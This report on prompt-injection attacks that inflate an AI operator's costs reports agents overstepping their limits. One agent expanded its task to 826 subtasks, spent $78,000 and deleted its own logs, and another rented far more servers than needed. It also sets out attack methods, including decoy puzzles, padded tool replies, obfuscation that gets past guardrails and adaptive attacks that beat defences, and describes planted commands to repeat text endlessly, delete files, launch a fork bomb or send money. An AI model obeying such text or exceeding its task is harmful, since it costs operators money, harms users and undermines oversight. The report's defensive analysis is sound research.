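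| False safety alarm | A refusal or a blocked action | An overcautious filter |
| Loop | A task that stalls or fails | A planning error by the agent |
| Full server memory | Slow replies to unrelated questions | A peak in traffic |

A delay of several minutes will probably lead to complaints, and the operator can trace it through records of time and token use. A loop also appears in those records as a repeated action, although *Breaking Agents* describes loops as one of the most common agent failures even without an attack.

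Jamming is the hardest to notice. The user gets a quick, polite reply that the documents don't contain the answer, and may never learn that they do. A short refusal may also cost no more than a normal answer, so an operator who monitors only spending and speed would miss it. To find the document causing the refusal, the operator could repeat the question with one retrieved document removed at a time and see whether the answer returns.

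## What do the reported increases amount to in money?

An operator can't tell from a 46-fold or 14,293-fold increase in tokens how much money is at stake. That also depends on how many requests read the planted content and on what the extra tokens cost:

daily loss = *R* × *e* × *s* × *x* × *p*

*R* is the number of requests a day, *e* is the share of requests in which the model reads the planted content, and *s* is the share of those in which the attack works. *x* is the number of extra tokens per successful attack, and *p* is the price per token.

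### A worked case

This case assumes 100,000 requests a day, with the model reading the planted content in 1 or 10 percent of them. Only the token counts come from an experiment. OverThink raised GPT-5's reasoning on the FreshQA questions from 560 to 3,610 tokens, so *x* is 3,050.

| Share exposed (assumed) | Price per million output tokens | Extra cost per exposed request | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
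| 1% | $10 | 3.05 cents | $30.50 |
| 10% | $10 | 3.05 cents | $305 |
| 1% | $50 | 15.25 cents | $152.50 |
| 10% | $50 | 15.25 cents | $1,525 |

When Bai, Huang and colleagues studied agents' spending (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026), GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens. OpenAI now charges the same for GPT-6.2 Sol's output and $50 for GPT-6 Astra's.

The $50 rows assume that a more expensive model would generate as many extra tokens as GPT-5 did. This is plausible, since Kumar and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, which also cost $50, generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack. They say the price has risen more than 16-fold since Claude 3.7, from $3 to $50, but $3 was Claude 3.7's input price. Its output price was $15, so the price of a reasoning token slightly more than tripled. The output price has since fallen to $40 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

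The calculation sets the success rate, *s*, to 1. This doesn't exaggerate the loss here, because 3,610 is an average over the test questions, including any on which GPT-5 ignored the puzzle, and a lower *s* would count those failures twice. For results that cover only successful attempts, *s* should be the actual success rate. OTora's increases, for example, apply only after the agent has opened the attacker's page.

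The operator also pays for the input and the visible answer, so the cost of a request rises less than the amount of reasoning. GPT-5 read about 7,500 input tokens per question and wrote a visible answer of about 40 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, such a request costs 2.1 cents normally and 5.2 cents with the planted passage, so the 6-fold increase in reasoning raises the cost 2.5-fold. The operator's normal bill would be $2,100 a day, and the attack would add 1.5 percent to it if 1 percent of requests were exposed, or 15 percent if 10 percent were.

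GPT-5 used 15,500 reasoning tokens when the passage was both tailored to the page and improved by the automated search. This stronger attack would raise the smallest loss in the table from $30.50 to about $149 a day and the largest from $1,525 to about $7,470.

### Large multiples and small sums

The formula doesn't include the multiple by which reasoning grew, and a larger multiple can go with a smaller added cost. GPT-5's reasoning tokens rose 20-fold on SQuAD and 6-fold on FreshQA, but the extra tokens cost 2.8 cents per question on SQuAD and 3.05 cents on FreshQA.

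*Persistent Billable State* shows a much larger gap between multiples and money. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of 78 sessions that ran on models with a listed price:

| Type of session | Sessions | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Similar padding in every reply | 16 | $1.43 | $3.40 |
| Padding that varies in format and length | 14 | $1.18 | $2.99 |
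| Small replies that grow later | 19 | $0.53 | $0.72 |
| Replies that grow on a fixed schedule | 14 | $0.34 | $1.37 |
| Rotation among three tools | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 |
| Prompts for long analyses | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 |

The peak amplification is 14,293 times the session's first call, and the maximum cost is $3.40. If the first call has 100 tokens, that amplification produces about 1.4 million input tokens, which cost $2.86 at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price.

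The typical harmless session scored between 1 and 55 on this measure, depending on the model, and one harmless session on GPT-4o reached 209. The average attacked session cost about 60 times as much money as the average harmless one. Even that comparison is rough, because there were only nine harmless sessions and they involved a different task.

An extra 80 cents per session is still far more than OverThink's 3 cents per question. If 1,000 sessions a day were attacked this way, the operator would lose about $800 a day. For agents, it is easier to replace *x* × *p* in the formula with the extra cost of an attacked session over a normal one, because a session mixes fresh input, cached input and output at different prices.

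### Caching, batch size and self-hosting

Zhang and colleagues applied the full input price to every input token in these 78 sessions, so a provider that cached the repeated text would have charged less. Cached input for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20 cents per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate. At these rates, the 990,000 input tokens in the earlier 20-call example would cost $7.92 without a cache, or about 95 cents if all the repeated text came from the cache, not counting the charge for storing the text.

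Real sessions often get less than the full discount. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, the cache supplied only about 15 percent of the input on a workflow's first run. Caches also expire, some after five minutes, so a tool that replied slowly enough could make the operator pay the full rate for the next call.

Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding sessions, even though each cached token cost far less than any other kind of token.

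An operator that rents or owns its hardware has no fixed price per token. Its cost per token depends on batch size, the number of requests the server works on at once. Suppose a server costs $10 an hour (all the figures in this example are assumptions). Working on one request at a time, it generates 50 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost about $56. With 40 requests in the batch, each may slow to 40 tokens a second, but the server generates 1,600 a second in total, so a million tokens cost about $1.74. OverThink's 3,050 extra tokens would cost about 17 cents at a batch size of one and about half a cent at a batch size of 40.

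These are average costs. The operator pays for the server whether it is busy or not, so extra tokens at a quiet hour add little cost beyond electricity. With 10,000 exposed requests a day, the attack would use 5.3 hours of the full server's time. The operator might need a second server, at $240 a day, if those requests arrived at the busiest time of day, but otherwise it might pay almost nothing extra.

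Operators that buy tokens pay the same price whatever the provider's batch size. Discounts for work that can wait, up to 50% on Anthropic's rate card, reduce the loss in proportion. Faster service increases the loss; Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, for example, doubles the price of every token.

### What the attack costs the attacker

Preparing the text is cheap. If we also assume that the search for a good puzzle takes 100 trials of 10,000 tokens each, it costs $10 at GPT-5's output price. A tailored passage also needs separate work for each page.

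Tailored passages take more work, but they can produce more reasoning. On o1, the general passage produced more, but in a small test on GPT-5, the tailored passage led to 13,600 reasoning tokens and the hand-written general one to 3,600. Kumar and colleagues expect attackers to save tailored passages for pages that many users' questions depend on.

Getting the application to read the injected text may be the expensive part of an attack. A product review takes minutes to write, but the application may rarely use it to answer questions. Popular pages have editors who may remove the text, and taking over a tool service that operators already trust takes skill and time. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues estimate what this step would cost. Zhang and colleagues also don't estimate how common such attacks are or what would motivate them.

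The text also has to stay online for the losses to add up. In the $30.50-a-day case, a passage costs the operator about $2.54 if an editor removes it after two hours and $3,050 if it stays up for 100 days.

The same passage can also reach many operators. If 200 of them each lost $30 a day, the total would be $6,000 a day, but no single operator would have much reason to investigate. This suits an attacker who wants to cause general damage. It is less useful for hurting one competitor, because the attacker would have to find content that the competitor's application reads often.

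### How normal spending can hide an attack

Bai and colleagues ran a coding agent four times on each of 500 real software problems with each of eight models. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

The differences between problems were larger still. Averaged over models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Even at GPT-5's cached rate of 12.5 cents per million tokens, that difference would come to about 88 cents, which is more than the average attacked session cost in *Persistent Billable State*. An increase that stands out among short document searches could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a hard problem in a coding agent's records.

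Operators can't easily tell in advance what a task should cost. Human experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to token use, and 6.7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agents' own estimates were also poor. They correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and they tended to be too low for every model.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that users could substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks by specifying the task more carefully. It also describes a lightweight probe that predicts the cost of a new task, which might give operators a better baseline than the agent's own estimate.

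Expensive normal runs can look like attacks. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, agents in the most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and the extra work brought little or no gain in accuracy. An agent that an attacker has trapped in a loop may leave a similar record.

An operator can detect a cost increase more reliably from the average of many sessions than from a single session. Suppose session costs have a standard deviation of half their mean, and an attack raises the cost by 25 percent, as the simplest attack did in Zhang and colleagues' four-turn test on Groq. The average of about 36 attacked sessions would then be three standard errors above normal. But if only 1 percent of sessions are exposed, the average across all sessions rises by 0.25 percent, and reaching the same threshold would take about 360,000 sessions. Agent costs have a long upper tail, so the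 number of sessions needed would probably be higher in practice.

### When the loss is serious

For a chatbot that runs on a cheap model and draws on many sources, the loss is usually trivial. At GPT-6 Luna's output price of 50 cents per million tokens, the extra reasoning from 1,000 exposed requests a day would cost about $1.50 a day. Paying an engineer to investigate the attack would cost more than letting it run for months.

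The loss becomes serious when a large share of requests depends on one source, such as the documentation of a popular software library, when agents work for long periods without supervision, or when the operator earns little on each request. If the operator in the worked case charges 3 cents for an answer that costs 2.1 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, it earns $900 a day. With 1 percent of requests exposed, the attack reduces that by about $31. With 10 percent exposed, it reduces it by about a third, and above roughly 29 percent the operator loses money overall.

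### What studies should report

To estimate what an attack would add to their own bills, operators need the cost of the same task on the same model, with and without the attack. They also need separate token counts for fresh input, cached input and output, so they can apply their own prices. A typical value is more useful than a peak, and a study should state whether its figures include failed attempts.

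For agents, the limit on session length matters as much as the token counts. The surviving records of Zhang and colleagues' main experiment do not include that limit or the cache settings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $3.40 maximum came from the attack and how much from the number of turns the researchers allowed.

Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of attack benchmarks that recommends reporting tokens, delay, cost, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. The attacker's budget should include the work of getting the content retrieved and keeping it online. For self-hosted models, a study should also report the batch size and the server's load before the attack.

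## Has this been seen outside research?

People have put instructions for AI systems on thousands of public web pages, and some of them ask for endless output. No operator appears to have confirmed losing money to such an instruction. Three studies published in 2026 looked for such text on the web. News reports also describe AI agents that ran up large bills without any attacker.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

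Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (server addresses, usually one per website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and looked for them in each page and its HTTP headers. These headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display.

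The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked whether the text was addressed to a machine. They accepted matches in headers automatically, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The paper's headline figure of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts includes extra results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers and devices. The researchers searched both only for known phrases, so the extra results provide more examples but don't show how common injections are.

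Site owners wrote 80.6 percent of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6 percent were in material that third parties posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8 percent, or 220 cases, were in comments and similar user contributions. The product review that raised a retailer's costs in an earlier example would belong to this small group.

The researchers inferred each author's aim from the wording:

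| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 |

One injection can count under several aims. Almost all of the disruptive injections tell the model to produce worthless output, such as random strings, repeated nonsense or enough text to fill the context window. The researchers had no category for raising the operator's costs, so the table can't show how common that aim was.

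### Requests for endless text and for an error

Most of the injections are near-copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 percent of the cases. The most common template, with 3,504 cases, is an instruction to output a series of random numbers, which might take fewer tokens than a normal answer.

Two other common templates would affect an operator more directly. One is an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely (1,023 cases on 1,018 hosts). If GPT-6 Astra followed it, the model would stop at its limit of 128,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40. The other is an instruction to stop with an error (1,181 cases on 5 hosts). Following it would cost the operator very little, but the user would get no answer.

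The injections on the 1,018 hosts may come from very few authors. Common Crawl contained injections on only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 came from Censys or Shodan. The figures also nearly match those for a header called X-LLM, which carried 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. Most likely, one organisation or one piece of software added the same header to about a thousand servers. An application that extracts only a page's text, like the museum chatbot described earlier, would never pass that header to the model.

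### How often models obeyed

To test whether models follow such instructions, the researchers picked 100 different injections at random and chose one page containing each. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The formats were the extracted text, the HTML code, the full server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They checked the results of all 5,200 trials by hand.

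| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed (size not public) | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models reading extracted text. Text extraction removes the clues that a passage was hidden, such as code that gives it the same colour as the background, so the model receives the passage as ordinary page text. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

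In this test, errors that prevented a summary were eight times as common as cases where a model followed the planted instructions. The researchers attribute the errors to HTML code and server responses that were too long for some models' context windows.

These trials don't show how much the pages would cost an operator, because the researchers recorded whether a model complied but not how many tokens it used. A reasoning model can use tokens deciding to ignore an instruction. The trials also covered only one short task. An agent that keeps the page in its conversation would process the instruction again at every step.

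### What a phrase search misses

About 99 percent of the injections contain instructions for the model to abandon its task and do something else. The figure is this high partly because the researchers searched for wording of that kind. OverThink's decoy problems and the filler that a malicious tool returns page after page can both work without that wording. The method is therefore least likely to find attacks that keep the user's answer correct.

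The archive also lacks tool replies and most pages behind a login, and a site can show planted text to AI agents while sending a clean page to the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound for explicit injections in text.

The injections they found tend to stay online. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection. Small losses can add up when planted text lasts this long. However, injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, which applications probably fetch less often.

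### A page that never ends and a command that exhausts a machine

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes another search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Google looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and had people review the results.

One site contains an injection meant to send AI readers to a separate page that streams text without end. Google suggests that the author may want to waste resources or cause timeouts. Of the examples in the three studies, this one comes closest to a deliberate attack on an operator's resources. Google reports no case of an AI system opening the page. An application with a download limit would soon stop loading it, but if an application passed on as much text as GPT-6 Astra accepts, the operator would pay $9.22 for the input to a single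 call.

Google also found a 32 percent increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This is poor evidence that attacks on operators are increasing, because Google gives no underlying counts and classes attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious, but not the endless page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, however, includes attempts to deter AI readers in the malicious group, which makes the increase look more relevant than it is.

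The same article covers findings from the security company Forcepoint, which saw identical templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, published 12 cases from its own monitoring in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). In one, hidden text on a page about accessibility settings asks the model to print a word five million times. GPT-6 Astra would reach its output limit before printing 3 percent of the repetitions. The team calls this "minor resource exhaustion" and rates its severity low. Khodayari and colleagues list the same request among their examples, so the two studies overlap.

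In another case, a page contains an objection to data scraping and instructions for the AI system to run two commands. The first would delete all the files on the machine. The second is a "fork bomb", a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer can't run anything else. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 rates this as critical, although it could work only on an agent that can run commands.

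The team rates severity by what each injection was apparently meant to do, because it has little information about which injections succeed. An operator may need to reverse this severity ranking. A fork bomb can't harm a support bot that can't run commands, but an injection that makes the bot generate a very long reply costs the operator money.

The team gives a medium rating to text that makes an assistant refuse to process a page, for example by setting off its safety filters. A shopping assistant's user might see the refusal as a fault in the assistant, as with the false safety alarms in the earlier experiments.

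### Who writes these instructions?

The researchers in all three studies inferred motives from the wording of the text and where it appeared. None reported asking the people who wrote it why they did so.

| Possible author | Evidence of injections | Evidence of attempts to waste an operator's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner who objects to scraping | Thousands of cases, mostly on the owners' own sites | The endless page, and possibly the requests for endless repetition |
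| Prankster | Many examples | Possibly some of the requests for repetition |
| Competitor | Text that promotes one product or job candidate over others | None |
| Extortionist | None | None |

Google found many pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone. The boundary between a prank and a protest is unclear, since someone who asks a model to print a word five million times may be protesting against scraping, joking, or both.

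Competitors use prompt injection, but in the known examples they use it to promote themselves. One passage in the data from Khodayari and colleagues instructs hiring software to give a candidate full marks and take points off everyone else. The studies contain no example of a company trying to run up a rival's bill. That scenario is still conjecture, as it was when Kelly and colleagues proposed it for cloud software in 2021.

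Extortion is conjecture too, and it would be hard to carry out. An extortionist has to show the victim that they can cause a loss, but someone who plants text on a page can't see the operator's bill. After a threat, the operator would also know to look for the text and could stop fetching the page. An attacker who can control an agent may prefer to take money directly. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found hidden text written to make agents send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

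### The site owners' case

Site owners can reasonably complain when AI companies copy or summarise their pages, since they pay to publish them and many haven't agreed to this use. They can list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but visitors are free to ignore it, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't consistently follow these rules. A login wall would be more effective, but it would also keep out human readers and search engines.

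A site owner who adds text to their own pages hasn't broken into anything, and the operator encounters the text only because its application fetched the page. Many of these messages only state a preference, such as forbidding the use of a page for training, setting out a licence, or asking AI summaries to include extra context. The report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 itself opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

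The argument is weaker for text that is meant to do damage. A request for random numbers or endless repetition doesn't specify which uses the owner would accept. The same text reaches both a company copying the whole site and an assistant fetching one page to answer a person's question. In the second case, the person may not get an answer, and the assistant's operator may pay for the extra tokens even if it follows robots.txt. A command to delete files could harm someone who has never scraped a site.

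Such text is also a poor defence, because models rarely followed it in the summary test. Without blaming either side, Khodayari and colleagues argue for machine-readable access rules that site owners can enforce, so that owners have an alternative to disrupting AI systems.

Some site owners want only to find out whether a visitor is an AI system. A job advertisement may include an instruction for AI tools to begin an application with a set phrase, which reveals applicants who used one. Others set traps that lead an agent to contact a particular address. The agent's operator might pay for an extra call, but only as a side effect.

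### Expensive accidents

Agents have run up much larger bills without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a global financial company used to investigate irregularities in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

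Churchill attributes the case to a Google Cloud and Mandiant report on AI in businesses, apparently Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered it for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

The average call cost about $3.30, nearly as much as the most expensive attacked session in *Persistent Billable State* ($3.40). At $3.40 per session, an attacker would need about 14,700 sessions to cause a $50,000 loss. With OverThink, which adds 3 cents of reasoning per question, the same loss would take about 1.7 million questions.

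An outsider who can submit records to a similar agent might be able to trigger the same behaviour on purpose, though nobody is known to have tried this. The broken record that started the loop contained no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch a record like it.

Two other cases are less well documented, and both reports come from the outlet Auton AI News. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a single prompt led a test version of OpenAI's coding agent to start 826 additional tasks in July 2026. The user had asked it to check a user interface, but the agent expanded the job to include servers, login systems and release work. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per task. The account had no spending cap or alerts.

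The second case involves a smaller bill. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that in May 2026 someone told an agent to scan a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large Amazon servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. Cross blames the lack of a cost ceiling or human approval. The agent's main expense was hardware, so a limit on tokens alone might not have prevented the loss.

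### Has any operator confirmed a loss?

A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no operator that had confirmed a loss from planted content. The coverage it found was about experiments. For example, Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports the 658-fold increase that Zhou and colleagues measured in a simulator.

Large losses from other causes, such as the runaway agents, reach the news. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) also reports that thieves using stolen access have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. If planted content had caused losses on that scale at several companies, at least one case would probably have become public.

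The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against small losses, which are easy to miss among normal variations in spending. An operator that does notice one may have no reason to report it publicly.

To confirm an attack, an operator would need a copy of the text its application fetched and the token counts for each affected request. It could then repeat the requests with and without the suspicious passage. The operator would need to have stored these records where the agent couldn't alter them. In the $78,000 case, the agent had deleted most of its own logs.

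## How well do prompt-injection defences work against these attacks?

Most prompt-injection defences are meant to stop a model from leaking data, taking a forbidden action or writing banned text. *CausalArmor* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, sorts them into three families: extra wording in the prompt, trained classifiers, and system designs that restrict what an agent can do. Some also make attacks on the operator cheaper to withstand, but only as a side effect, and several add costs of their own.

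### Why guardrails miss a decoy problem

Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink's general passage against three guardrails: Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, an open model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. None flagged the passage, so the model's reasoning grew as much as without a guardrail.

These guardrails look for signs that someone is trying to break a model's rules, such as strings of gibberish or requests for forbidden material. A planted Markov decision process contains neither. It is textbook mathematics, so a classifier that flagged it would also flag lecture notes and programming tutorials.

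Even a detector written for this kind of attack can let a decoy through. For *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a prompt was meant to exhaust a model's reasoning. They told it to treat unsolvable constraints, endless loops and gibberish as malicious, and maths problems, coding challenges and puzzles as normal. This makes sense for text that users type, since they may well want a Sudoku solved, but a Sudoku planted on a product page would also pass. A second judge checks the model's output and accepts long reasoning if it makes clear progress, as reasoning about a solvable puzzle usually does.

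Malicious tool replies can look just as ordinary. Zhang and colleagues built a malicious document search that reports more matches on the next page, as honest search services often do. They did not run a guardrail on their attacks, so there is no measured detection rate. But the signs of an attack are the length of the replies and the number of calls, and a classifier that judges one text at a time does not take either into account.

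A better detector would check whether a passage is relevant to the rest of the page. Kumar and colleagues expect this to expose the general passage, since a Markov decision process is out of place in an article about Mars. They designed the tailored passage to counter such a detector, which then has to determine whether a calculation about landing on Mars belongs in an article about Mars. Deleting the calculation may also delete facts that the reader needs, because the passage makes those facts depend on the result.

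Filters can more easily catch planted text that gives an open command, such as a request to repeat a word millions of times, but attackers can disguise the wording. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on a single scam page. Some had invisible characters between the letters or Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones, and a script assembled others after the page loaded. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers replaced letters with digits. Up to 100 percent of the altered instructions got past commercial guardrails, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and the target models still understood them.

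### Filtering and paraphrasing the page

An operator can also change the external text before it reaches the main model. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the MuSR stories. In one, GPT-4o removed everything it classified as irrelevant to the user's question. In the other, a model paraphrased the text, which might break up the puzzle but keep the story's meaning.

| Defence | Planted passage | Reasoning tokens | Compared with no attack | Accuracy | Answers on topic |
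|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 1× | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 6.9× | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 5.6× | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 0.8× | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 0.5× | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 1.5× | 40% | 100% |

The paper's text doesn't match its table in several places. Accuracy for the filtered tailored passage is 40 percent in the text but 30 percent in the table, and a later sentence saying that accuracy fell by roughly half fits the table. The text calls the filter effective at removing decoys, but with the general passage, reasoning stayed at more than five times its normal level. It also calls the increase left after paraphrasing the tailored passage "substantial", although it was only 1.5-fold. The conclusion describes the defences as largely ineffective, yet in three of the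 four tests the model used no more than 1.5 times its normal reasoning.

The table also omits results for the tailored passage without a defence, so we can't tell how much reasoning either method removed in that case. It reports accuracy rising from 60 to 100 percent under an undefended attack, which is hard to believe because the same kind of passage lowered most models' accuracy on MuSR's murder mysteries. All the accuracy figures are multiples of ten, which suggests a small number of questions. The results show that both methods can reduce reasoning and harm answers, but not by how much.

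The filter did worst with the general passage. The answers scored zero for staying on topic, which means they were only about the puzzle. Most likely, GPT-4o kept the puzzle and deleted the story because the planted instructions describe the puzzle as essential to the user's question. If so, the text meant to mislead the main model also misled the filter. The operator still paid for the long reasoning, and the user got a useless answer.

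Operators could instead split a page into pieces and keep those most similar to the question, a method that Kumar and colleagues mention but did not test separately. Similarity scoring doesn't involve following instructions, so a false claim of importance would be less likely to get a passage kept. A tailored passage would still score well because it shares the page's subject.

Paraphrasing worked best against the general passage, where reasoning fell below its normal level. It probably removed numbers or rules that the model needed to solve the puzzle. It may also have removed details from the story, since accuracy was ten points lower than without an attack.

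Paraphrasing every page can cost more than the attack. In the earlier worked case, the operator would pay about $450 a day for GPT-6 Luna to rewrite the 7,500 input tokens of each of the 100,000 daily questions. The attack cost between $30.50 and $305 a day, with output at $10 per million tokens.

Filtering can be cheaper because it shortens the text. If GPT-6 Luna kept 1,500 of the 7,500 tokens, filtering would cost about $150 a day. The main model would process 6,000 fewer tokens per question, which would save $1,200 a day at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price. If the answers stayed correct, the filter would be worth having even without an attacker.

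Tool replies often have a fixed format, so an ordinary program can shorten them. When Zhang and colleagues compared ways of storing earlier replies, the host generated the summaries without calling a model. With these summaries, agents using one provider's model completed 10 of 12 tasks that required earlier records, and agents using the other provider's model completed 11 of 12. Agents completed far fewer when the host deleted the replies. Such a program won't follow planted instructions to keep the padding. But it needs rules for which facts to keep, and these are much harder to write for an arbitrary web page.

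### Labels around outside text

Many applications mark external content and warn the model about it. In a typical version from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the application puts start and end labels around each tool reply and tells the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Another version puts the user's task in brackets at the start and reminds the model of it after every reply.

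The labels use few tokens. If they add 30 tokens to each reply, they add 5,700 input tokens to the earlier 20-call session, which already used 990,000.

Prompt-injection defences may help against OverThink, because most of its effect comes from the instructions that get the model to solve a puzzle. Labelling text as untrusted is less useful against a tool reply indicating that there are more results on the next page. Such a reply gives information rather than a command, and an agent that ignored it would fail at searches where there really are more results.

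None of these works measured labels against a slowdown attack. Labels appear to work well against hijacking until the attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). For most of the 12, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

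Two of the 12 defences try to stop injections through wording alone. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. An automated search that kept rewriting the attack raised the success rate to more than 95 percent for both. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

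One of the successful attacks described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. OverThink's general passage presents its puzzle in a similar way. Repeating the user's question doesn't counter this framing, because the model still treats the added task as part of answering the question.

An attacker who plants text on a web page has less opportunity to adapt. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* needs a score after each attempt, so this attacker would have to tune the text on a copy of the defence and hope that it also works against the original. Commercial guardrails and common label formats are easy to copy, so an operator shouldn't rely on this limitation for long.

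Labelling also depends on models paying attention to the markers. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes planted text written in the style of a model's own reasoning, which models seem to treat as their own. Removing reasoning tags from the input doesn't reliably stop the attack, because it can work without them. Preliminary tests also suggested that warnings in the operator's instructions become less effective as the context grows. If that holds more widely, padding a tool's replies would weaken the warnings about that tool.

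### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers also train models to give some instructions priority over others, so that a model follows the operator and the user but ignores a command inside a web page. StruQ and Meta SecAlign fine-tune a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues tested these two defences and ten others, and adaptive attacks got past all 12.

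Operators have little control over this training. Kashyap and colleagues point out that it requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers, and that someone has to repeat it as models change. Operators who buy tokens get whatever ranking the provider has trained.

The usual tests of this training also can't detect a slowdown attack. StruQ's evaluation checks whether an attacker can replace the model's answer with a fixed phrase. A model could pass every time and still use 7,000 tokens on a puzzle before giving the right answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between injections that give an agent a different task and injections that feed it false content while it works on the correct task. Its injection tests cover only the first kind. Decoy problems and padded replies fit neither description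 well, since the user's task can stay the same and the content can be true.

Better ranking could still reduce the cost of OverThink, for the same reason as labels. In the comparison with ExtendAttack, o3 largely ignored the decoy, while the smaller o3-mini did not. An operator has to count tokens under attack, as well as check answers, to know whether a provider's training helps.

### Separating the plan from the data

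CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to work without relying on a model to recognise attacks. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a "privileged" model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a "quarantined" model reads the external content but has no access to tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules. If a planted document changes the address for an email, the program can block the email. CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo.

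Using a quarantined model to read untrusted pages protects the agent's actions, but the operator still pays to process a page that contains a decoy problem. Some model has to read the page to answer the question, and the quarantined model can still reason about the decoy problem without access to tools.

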